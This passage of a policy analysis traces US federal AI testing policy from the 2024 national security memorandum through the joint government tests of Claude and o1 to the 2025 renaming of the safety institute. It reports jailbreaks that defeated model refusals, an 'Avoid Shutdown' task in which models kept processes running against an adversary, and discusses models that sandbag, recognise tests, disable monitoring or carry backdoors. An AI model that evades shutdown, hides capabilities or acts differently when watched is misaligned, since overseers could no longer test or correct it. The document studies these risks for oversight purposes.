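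The memorandum gave the control domain a responsible agency and a test with a deadline, both of which it had lacked under the 2023 order. Control still had much less support than weapons or hacking. If AISI stopped testing for autonomy, no other agency had a duty to take over, whereas the NSA would have continued with cyber risk and Energy with nuclear risk. The memorandum also required eight agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, which could include interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Such research might one day help to catch a deceptive model, but this requirement had no deadline and didn't mention control.

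### One model through the scheme

Suppose an American company finishes training a general-purpose model in early March 2025 and plans to release it on 1 May. The company agrees to every test, and the agencies have met all their deadlines so far.

1. On 10 March the company gives the model to AISI, the NNSA and the NSA. The nuclear and cyber testers should have been ready since 21 February.
2. In March and April AISI runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, for autonomous malicious behavior, and for the ability to build other dangerous models. If it finishes by 22 April, the model counts as one of the two it has to test.
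3. By 9 April the NNSA completes its nuclear and radiological evaluation, because it has no more than 30 days from receiving the model. It tests the model as supplied and, where appropriate, a version with extra training that might improve its answers.
4. The NSA has no time limit for an individual model. Say it finishes its cyber tests on 15 April.
5. On 1 May the company releases the model. AISI should have given the company its feedback by then. No classified chemical or biological test was due, since the roadmap for such tests isn't due for another three weeks.
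6. By 21 July AISI and Energy send the president their first reports on what they have found, up to 81 days after the release.

The Department of Energy has until 9 May to share its results with AISI, and the NSA has until 15 May, so both sets of results could arrive after the model's public release. The agencies could move faster, but the memorandum does not require anyone to delay a release until all the results are in.

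If AISI discovered in late April that the model could break into well-defended networks unaided, it could recommend changes, but the company could ignore them and release the model on schedule. If the company had refused to take part in March, AISI would not have missed its target, because the order to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation".

### The separate rules for government use

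The White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) alongside the memorandum. It governs how defense, intelligence and other agencies use AI in national security systems. For example, it bars them from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist, it requires agencies to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices for up to a year at a time, according to the copy in AGORA.

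Some of the high-impact uses resemble the priority domains, including work on sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and malicious software that lets AI rewrite code and spread without human oversight. But these entries concern how an agency might use AI. Section 3.3 covers whether a company's chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent, and a footnote to the framework excludes the development of general AI testing methods from the framework's scope. Under section 3.3, the agency that wants to use a system, not AISI, judges whether it is fit for national security use.

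### Reactions for and against

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum as the country's "first-ever strategy" for using AI and managing its risks in national security, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the think tank CSIS, called it "by far the most comprehensive articulation yet" of policy in the area. Breaking Defense (2024) wrote that the memorandum and framework regulated sensitive uses of AI instead of banning them, without hindering rapid progress in the technology race with China.

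In *The National Security Memo on AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 mandatory tasks for agencies in the memorandum. He thought few technologies in the past 75 years had received as much attention from the top of the government. He noted that earlier Biden administration documents on AI had often offered only general principles or excluded national security systems.

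An early critical essay in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, accepted that new bodies inside the executive branch might be enough to make officials justify their decisions to one another. But it urged Congress and close allies to find out how the government was carrying out the memorandum. This concern applies especially to section 3.3, because the yearly reports on test results went to the president and other agencies, and the memorandum didn't require anyone to publish them or send them to Congress.

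Shaw reported that some conservative critics objected to Biden's wider AI policy because it treated safety mainly as a way to prevent harm, while they wanted safety to help speed up adoption. Others suspected that large technology companies would use safety concerns to hold back their competitors. The Trump administration later made a similar case against the memorandum itself. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single vendors.

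These charges have little to do with section 3.3. Critics might call the provision on civil rights testing ideological, but the tests were voluntary and placed no burden on agencies that wanted to adopt AI. The complaint about vendors is also hard to reconcile with the text, which directed officials to simplify procurement so that less experienced companies could compete and the government could choose from a wide range of systems. The complaint may be fairer as a criticism of what agencies bought.

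### What happened after January 2025

The first testing deadline, 21 February 2025, came 32 days after President Trump took office, and every other testing deadline came later. Biden signed the memorandum 12 days before the election, so the deadlines would have fallen in the next presidential term whoever won. Officials who had no part in choosing the tests decided how much effort to put into them. The taskings are therefore good evidence of what Biden's White House wanted the agencies to test, but weak evidence of what the agencies did.

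The memorandum stayed in force after President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The review he had ordered on his first day was due to produce recommendations by 6 March 2025, but a month after that date Brianna Rosen, host of Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, described the memorandum as still in place "for now". Her guest, Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, was waiting to see the outcome of the review.

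In January 2025 Shaw thought most of the testing provisions might survive, since they put no obligations on companies. But he warned that the new administration could repeal the whole memorandum, and that a president could informally tell agency heads to stop or change the work. The memorandum's formal status therefore does not reliably show what agencies were doing.

The White House fully repealed the 2024 memorandum on 5 June 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it "and associated guidance", a phrase that presumably includes the companion framework. The old memorandum had lasted a little over 19 months, and every fixed deadline in section 3.3 had passed. The longest, 540 days for guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research, ran out on 17 April 2026. The agencies had been under orders to do all of this work, but the memorandum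 gave nobody a right to enforce it against the government.

The testing provisions in the public text of NSPM-11 cover whether the AI that defense and intelligence agencies use is secure and works as it should. The public text doesn't require anyone to test private companies' models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, or for system autonomy, and the Commerce Department has no role in the memorandum. The agencies' systems have to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, so a tool that escaped its operators' control would fail that standard. The concern with control therefore remains, but it applies to AI that the government buys or builds, whereas AISI's autonomy tests were meant to protect the public from models that anyone might use.

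A classified annex to the new memorandum is also due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and could contain testing orders that the public text lacks. The NSA's work on cyber risks also has a newer basis in the separate executive order of June 2026, which, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made the NSA one of three agencies responsible for setting up classified benchmarking.

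Specialists disagreed about how big a change NSPM-11 was. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC criticized it for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interpreted it and the June executive order as a turn towards caution after a period in which companies had faced relatively few restrictions.

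*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate assessments by Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" in policy for the national security agencies. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, described testing as moving from NIST, a civilian body, to the national security agencies.

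Nguyen's description needs a qualification because the 2024 memorandum had already left agencies to do their own testing of systems they planned to use. AISI's job was to test for dangers to the public, and NSPM-11 neither continues that job nor gives it to anyone else. Horowitz may well be right about continuity in the government's own use of AI, but his judgment doesn't cover the testing of private models. Commerce could still test those models under its own authority, but it no longer had the president's 2024 instruction to do so.

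The companion framework is the clearest case of a completed task, since the White House released it with the memorandum. AISI also tested models and published draft guidance around the turn of the year, work relevant to its two main tasks for April 2025. It is harder to tell from outside whether the NSA and Energy built their classified tests on time, or whether the roadmap for chemical and biological testing was ever finished. Energy and Commerce each had to report to the president in detail on their work by 21 July 2025, and the NSA had to report through the intelligence director. None had to publish its report, so the lack of an announcement would not show that the work went undone.

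## The AI Safety Institute's tests and guidance, 2024 to January 2025

The 2024 memorandum set out what the White House wanted AISI to test. The institute's publications from 2024 and January 2025 show what it actually worked on, and they are the baseline for judging whether its focus changed later. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones AISI tested, and the institute now has a different name.

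### Founding, strategy and company agreements

The Commerce Department announced AISI on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it inside NIST. The institute's strategy, published in May 2024, had three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good safety practices, and to support the institutions and networks working on AI safety. The goals did not specify a type of harm, so AISI could have followed the strategy by working mainly on biological weapons, discrimination or loss of control.

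On 29 August 2024 AISI announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. AISI planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were voluntary and gave AISI no power to stop a release.

### Two joint tests with the United Kingdom

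The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they shared early findings with the developer before the model came out.

In November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared it with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on o1 and added the upgraded Claude to the comparison models. They didn't test o1's safeguards and gave no reason, but their version of o1 lacked some of the protections planned for the public model, so a safeguards test would have been hard to interpret.

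For practical tasks, the testers ran each model as an agent. Their software described the task to the model, then ran each of the model's proposed commands on an isolated computer and showed the model the result, until the model finished or ran out of steps.

The table gives the main scores. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models in the same test.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
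|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking contest problems (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine-learning tasks (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

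The institutes counted a hacking problem as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. They gave o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in their summary but 36% in their detailed results.

#### Biology

AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. It chose five of the eight categories, which contain 1,166 questions. For example, a model must find the fault in a laboratory protocol or plan how to copy a piece of DNA into another organism. The LAB-Bench paper also gives the scores of PhD-level experts.

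Claude did worse than the experts on protocols, DNA cloning and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than they did on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. o1 matched the experts only on tables, though it also reached their level on the cloning questions when AISI ran each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

Multiple-choice questions can overstate the ability of a model that is good at ruling out wrong answers. To check for this, AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without the answer options, and most scores fell. Some of o1's mistakes were tiny, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 instead of 379.

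AISI tested ordinary research skills and avoided questions about biological weapons. None of the tests measured uplift. AISI said it was still uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk, and that trials with people in laboratories would give a better indication. UK AISI didn't publish its biology results for either model, so the institutes may have known more than they reported.

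#### Hacking

The hacking tests used "capture the flag" problems, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. AISI took 40 from professional-level competitions. UK AISI used 47. Its staff and outside experts had written 32 of these privately, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. UK AISI rated its problems by the skill a person would need, using levels such as "apprentice", which means one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

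o1 solved 18 of AISI's 40 problems, and the best comparison models solved 14. With so few problems, chance matters a great deal. For a success rate of 45% on 40 pass-or-fail problems, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39), or about 8 percentage points, so the 10-point lead could easily have been smaller or larger with a different set. The lead still means something, because o1 solved every problem that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them could.

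No model in either test solved any of the 16 problems that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI also had a person help Claude with some problems it had failed alone. In one, Claude sometimes suggested the right weakness but could not write a working attack, even after the tester supplied the strategy and part of the code. Such tests are closer to real misuse, where a human attacker would step in when the model got stuck.

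#### Software, AI development and safeguards

AISI gave the models machine-learning programs to improve, such as one that identifies sea animals in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting version, and 100% meant matching the best human result or, if there was none, the best possible score. Claude's average of 57% was higher than its predecessor's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

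When AISI retested the same Claude model for the o1 report, the model's average fell to 49%. Between the two tests, AISI had changed the limits on each attempt and increased the number of attempts from five to ten. The eight-point drop for an unchanged model is about as large as Claude's original lead over its predecessor, so model rankings in this domain deserve little weight.

The safeguards test gave a clearer result. The institutes sent Claude harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the responses in AISI's test got the lowest helpfulness score. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored four or five out of five. One attack that UK AISI had developed against the older Claude made the new one comply with 77.8% of requests on the first attempt, and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. The institutes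 concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, which matched earlier research on other models.

The requests in this test covered cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, illegal drugs and other crimes. The test was the only published part of either exercise that dealt with chemical weapons, and it measured whether Claude would answer, not whether its answers would help anyone build such a weapon.

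#### Limits of the tests

The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether either model was safe to release. They tested each model only briefly and spent far less on each task than a person would be paid to do it. Both limits could make the models look less capable than they were. o1 also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their setup to reduce these problems, but said a version of o1 better suited to tools might score higher.

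In a third exercise that autumn, AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages, rather than on dangerous abilities. The tests ran between October and November. According to NIST, the institutes wanted to learn how to run tests jointly, and they knew that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between strong models.

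### Whether the tests measured loss of control

Neither joint test checked whether a model would, without being told to, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities or resist its operators. Some tasks did measure skills a model would need to escape control.

One example is the AI development tasks, which the institutes said they included for two reasons. Automation could make AI progress faster and harder to study, and a general-purpose model that couldn't carry out cyberattacks itself might help build one that could. The second reason matches the memorandum's concern about models that automate the building of other dangerous models. UK AISI also included hacking tasks that required a model to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. Claude failed all eight of these tasks at apprentice level or above, although UK AISI said it had too few suitable tasks to draw strong conclusions.

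The closest thing to a control test was "Avoid Shutdown", a group of 28 tasks in the o1 exercise. UK AISI adapted them from METR, a research organization that tests how well AI systems work on their own. The agent had to set up a program that would write a particular value to a file after the agent was shut down, while an adversary tried to stop the program. o1 succeeded in 11% of its attempts and completed 57% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. The upgraded Claude scored 21% and 71%.

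These scores show that both models could sometimes keep a process running against opposition. The testers had told them to, so the scores don't show that either model would do this without instructions. US AISI and UK AISI classified the tasks as software engineering.

There was a reasonable case for testing abilities first. A model that can't carry out a long plan without help is unlikely to escape its operators, even if it is inclined to, and in late 2024 the models still failed most apprentice-level hacking tasks. But ability tests are only reliable if the model performs as well as it can. A model that deliberately did badly would look safe, and the institutes reported no check for this.

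OpenAI was already researching how to monitor o1's written reasoning for signs of deception, as it reported in the model's system card, the document that describes its safety testing. AISI's reason for avoiding the subject therefore can't have been that nobody knew how to start, though OpenAI had advantages that an outside tester might lack, such as unrestricted access to its own model. The system card also mentioned the institutes' tests but left out their results.

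### The two drafts of the misuse guidance

AISI's main guidance for developers was NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. AISI published a draft on 26 July 2024, the deadline for several of Commerce's tasks under Executive Order 14110, and accepted comments until 9 September. *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, lists the draft among five products the department announced to mark the date.

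The July draft covered deliberate harm to individuals, public safety and national security. Its examples included developing weapons and offensive cyberattacks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on draft guidelines*.

The updated draft, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. It names CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. It applies only to marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do.

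The biggest addition for the priority domains was two appendices, a 16-page one that applies the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and another that applies it to cyber misuse. They are close to the guidance the memorandum had ordered in October. Nuclear and radiological weapons appear among the examples but have no appendix, perhaps because the memorandum had assigned testing for nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

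The January draft asks developers to do seven things:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Reduce it before deployment.
6. Watch for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how they manage the risk.

In this method, a developer starts by considering what a person intent on harm wants, what resources they have and which steps the model would make easier. The draft also warns that cheap early tests may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests fail to confirm.

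This method doesn't fit a model that causes an accident or acts against its operators' wishes. There may be no malicious user in such cases, so refusing harmful requests and banning abusive customers would not stop the model. Guidance on misuse can therefore leave out accidents and autonomy by design without implying that they are unimportant. US AISI stated in a footnote that the draft does not cover accidental harms to public safety, and said elsewhere that the document leaves out some important risks.

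The January draft quotes the whole legal definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the example about evading human control, but gives developers no method for dealing with that example except where a malicious user is involved. Some of the draft's general advice might still help. For instance, testing a model before release could reveal an unexpected ability to act alone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the July draft as an important step but noted the need for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The January draft added detail on misuse instead. AISI might have planned a separate document on accidents, but it hadn't published one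 when the administration changed.

AISI does not appear to have finalized NIST AI 800-1. The comment period for the January draft ran until 15 March 2025, almost two months after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The memorandum, which the draft also cites as a basis, still applied. NIST's (2025) web page, last updated on 4 February 2025, presents the document as a second draft. In March 2026, Werner (2024) added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that still called it a draft, but the note describes the position only as of 14 August 2025. The guidance would have been voluntary even if finalized, so developers could still use the draft, but they had no settled federal text to follow.

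### TRAINS, the interagency testing group

On 20 November 2024, AISI announced a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). AISI chaired it. The other members came from:

- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
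- the National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research

The members were to develop new tests, assess national security risks and red-team models together. This gave AISI access to specialists it could not easily have hired, especially in nuclear weapons and real cyberattacks.

The announcement listed radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". It omitted system autonomy, although the memorandum had assigned that area to AISI less than a month earlier. The omission makes some sense because the group's members had decades of experience with weapons and hacking, but none had a comparable record of studying AI systems that escape control.

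Agencies in the group soon worked together on the o1 exercise. Specialists from CISA and the NSA read records of the hacking attempts and advised on how realistic the problems were, though US AISI and UK AISI did not describe this as TRAINS work.

### How far the work already centered on misuse

The table compares AISI's published work across the priority domains.

| Domain | Tests of Claude and o1 | January 2025 draft guidance | TRAINS list |
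|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Laboratory skills; Claude's refusals | Appendix shared with chemical | Named |
| Chemical weapons | Claude's refusals only | Appendix shared with biological | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Named as an example | Named |
| Cyberattack | Hacking tasks; Claude's refusals | Own appendix | Named |
| Loss of control | Related abilities only | Out of scope unless someone misuses the model | Not named |

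AISI's work therefore focused on misuse well before President Trump took office. Cyber and biology got the most attention. AISI published no test of whether a model would act against its operators, and no test of either model for discrimination or threats to privacy, which the memorandum had asked it to consider where appropriate.

This evidence covers only two full tests over a few months, and AISI chose what to publish. The institutes had finished testing Claude before Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October, so only the o1 test could have been a response to it. AISI also had three months left before the deadline for testing two models, so it might still have added proper tests of autonomy.

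Even so, a new administration that cared only about hacking and weapons could have kept most of this program. It would have had the most reason to cut the AI development tasks, which were the main part of AISI's testing relevant to loss of control.

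## The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, June 2025

By the end of the Biden administration, AISI had a testing program built mainly around hacking and biology. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a short statement that day describing what CAISI would do, which was the new administration's first public list of the AI risks it wanted tested. Officials had given several hints in the months before.

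### The first five months

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 23 January 2025. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It directed three presidential advisers to write an action plan within 180 days and also to review what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110.

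The order didn't mention weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. National security was one of the stated purposes of American dominance, so an official could easily defend AISI's hacking and biology tests. Work on discrimination was harder to defend because critics could call it an engineered social agenda. The order gave no guidance on tests of autonomy.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists four priorities from the speech: making American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and pursuing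 growth that helps workers.

Vance added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He also accused foreign adversaries of using AI software to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*), and promised to block such efforts. His accusation anticipated some of the tasks CAISI received in June.

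Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the summit's closing statement. Days later, the UK renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). This was a close precedent for the American change four months later.

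AISI's survival was in doubt by then. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and described AISI as "gutted". Most of AISI's staff were recent hires still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss.

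On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the expected number. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies and that none were technical staff. The February reports are therefore poor evidence that the administration dismantled AISI's testing, although the loss of its director and months of uncertainty probably did some damage.

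NIST also changed its terms for outside scientists working with AISI. The new agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a reprint of a Wired article. It asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which closely follows the wording of Executive Order 14179. NIST also removed work on tracing where content comes from and labeling AI-generated material. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the president's directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

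On 29 May, five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan that kept the word "safety" in the institute's name. The article also reported on an early draft press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Either the plan changed in the final days or officials had been considering several versions.

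### The statement and the 2024 memorandum

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for CAISI. The table compares them with section 3.3 of the White House's 2024 memorandum.

| Change | Subject | Memorandum, October 2024 | Statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Contact with industry | Government's primary contact for AI developers | Industry's primary contact in government |
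| Kept | Voluntary testing | Developers choose whether to take part | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Kept | Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Named | Named as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Narrowed | Guidance for developers | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Security |
| Dropped | System autonomy | Named | Absent |
| Dropped | Civil rights, privacy and discrimination | Tests where appropriate | Absent |
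| Dropped | Testing before release | Named | No timing given |
| Dropped | The word "safety" | In the body's name and the purpose of its tests | Only in the body's old name |
| Added | Foreign rivals' AI | Absent | Rivals' capabilities, use of foreign systems, state of competition |
| Added | Backdoors and malign foreign influence | Absent | Tests of adversaries' systems |
| Added | Foreign regulation | Absent | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" rules |

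Nuclear risk is also missing from the statement, but CAISI lost nothing there, because the Department of Energy already led that work.

The statement doesn't mention testing before release, and this omission could matter more. If testing finishes before release, the developer has a chance to fix problems before the public can use the model. The statement doesn't rule out early testing, and AISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for it. But CAISI could carry out every task on Lutnick's list without seeing a model before its release. The statement also sets no deadlines or minimum number of models.

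"Dropped" here means only that the statement leaves something out. A cabinet secretary can't repeal a presidential memorandum, and the 2024 memorandum stayed in force until June 2026. For a year, Commerce was formally required to maintain a testing capability that covered system autonomy, while its public description of the testing body omitted the subject. The memorandum probably influenced daily work less than the statement did, since its deadline for testing two models had passed in April and the staff answered to Lutnick.

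Most of the additions concern competition with other countries. CAISI had to assess the capabilities of adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international AI competition. It also had to work for American dominance of international AI standards. AISI had also worked with foreign governments, but Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) singled out opposition to foreign regulation as a new focus. Opposing foreign regulation has little to do with measuring what a model can do, and it could make foreign governments see CAISI's findings as less neutral.

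The statement directs CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave when it receives a particular signal. For example, a coding model might write secure programs for everyone except users at a certain company. The wording suggests that officials thought of covert behavior as something a hostile government puts into a model.

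A model could also learn during training to hide its behavior, without anyone intending it, and this could happen to an American company as easily as to a Chinese one. An attacker could also plant a backdoor in an American model by tampering with its training data. The statement's introduction mentions "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", so CAISI had some basis for examining American models, and many of the same testing methods would work on American and foreign models. But only the passage on adversaries' systems mentions covert behavior, whereas the memorandum's question about whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" applied to any frontier model.

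### What "demonstrable risks" could mean

The phrase that bears most directly on loss of control is in the task on unclassified testing. CAISI is to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement doesn't define "demonstrable", and the department's press office didn't immediately answer questions from CIO Dive, a trade publication, about how the new body differed from the old one. A risk might count as demonstrable if:

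- a test can show it
- it has already caused an incident outside the laboratory
- it comes from a person who misuses the model

These readings can give different answers about the same model. Suppose testers ask a model to make a program run faster, and the model also switches off a monitoring tool it was told to leave alone. If a test result is enough, the risk is demonstrable. If the phrase requires a real incident, the risk doesn't count until something similar happens outside the laboratory. If it requires a person to misuse the model, the risk never counts, because nobody asked the model to disable the tool.

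A demonstrable risk is most naturally one that an evaluation can demonstrate, because the sentence begins "In conducting these evaluations". The sentence before it refers to capabilities that "may pose risks to national security", which allows for harm that hasn't happened yet. Requiring an incident would also fit the examples poorly, because AISI's published evidence on biological and chemical weapons came from laboratory-skills questions and refusal tests, not from attacks.

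The examples support the misuse reading because they usually involve a human attacker. But "demonstrable" describes the evidence for a harm, not who causes it, and "cybersecurity" is broad enough to include a model that breaks into a network without instructions.

On the test reading, CAISI could study loss of control whenever it had a suitable test. The words "such as" leave the list open, and "focus" sets a priority without forbidding other work. AISI and its British counterpart had already tested models on a task that involved keeping a process running while an adversary tried to stop it, so at least some of the relevant abilities were demonstrable in this sense.

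There is still evidence that officials chose to leave autonomy out. The memorandum lists "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". Lutnick's statement has the first three items in the same order, in almost the same words, and stops just before autonomy. Whoever drafted it was probably working from the memorandum or a text based on it. The statement gives no reason for the omission. The drafters may have thought autonomy too speculative, or may have wanted a short list of risks that most readers would recognize.

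### Whether testers should use such a filter

Focusing on demonstrable risks suits a measurement agency. CAISI can report how many hacking problems a model solved, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Critics of the change accept part of this case. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) describes an approach focused on security as "well documented and measurable, but potentially narrow".

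However, the risk of a biological attack is also hard to measure. Nobody can safely demonstrate a full attack, so testers measure laboratory skills and try to infer the danger from them. They could treat loss of control similarly, by measuring whether a model can copy itself, disable monitoring or hide an ability from its testers. If indirect evidence is good enough for biology, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be good enough for loss of control. The measurability argument therefore supports demanding good tests for autonomy rather than leaving it off the list.

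The filter also matches the expertise available to CAISI through its interagency testing group, whose members specialized in hacking and weapons. But CAISI won't develop expertise in subjects it never works on. When Kelly left in February, she wrote that no other group in the government could match AISI's technical skill. She was praising her own team, but if she was right, no other federal office was better placed to work on autonomy.

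The best argument for the filter may be political. When AISI seemed likely to lose most of its staff in February, its defenders talked about weapons and China. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the cuts would deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called them "a gift to China". Neither comment mentioned models escaping control. A testing body is more likely to keep its budget if both parties already accept its mandate.

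The omission may not have been necessary, though. Axios reported in May that both Republicans and Democrats considered the institute important, when its tasks still included autonomy and officials were still considering a name with "Safety" in it. Including autonomy in the list of tests might have lost the institute very little support.

The main argument against the filter is that some dangers are hard to demonstrate before they cause harm. A model that can recognize a test may behave well until it is in use, so the first clear demonstration could be a serious accident. The reasoning could also become circular. If CAISI tests only for risks that someone has already demonstrated, and nobody else has the access needed to demonstrate loss of control, the lack of evidence will seem to justify not testing for it.

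A defender of the filter could reply that a small staff has to turn down some work, and that without a demand for evidence it could have to spend time on any imaginable danger. CAISI could add a risk later, when better evidence appeared. Meanwhile, its hacking tests would measure some of the skills that a model would need to escape.

This reply is reasonable if the evidence builds up gradually and someone is collecting it. The evidence changed quickly after June 2025. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that scenarios such as AI systems acting in ways their developers could neither anticipate nor control had begun to look "considerably less hypothetical" by that summer. A filter based on evidence can adapt to such a change, but reliable tests take time to build, so a testing body that waited for the evidence would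 have had to start building them just when it needed the results.

### Continuity or a change of priorities

ARI, which had opposed the February cuts, welcomed the announcement. Its press release, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Carson as calling the move a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and a sign that officials saw innovation and security as going together. Carson added that Congress still had to give CAISI enough money and authority. The release also traced NIST's work on frontier AI back to the first Trump administration. ARI had an interest in describing the work as bipartisan because that would help protect it.

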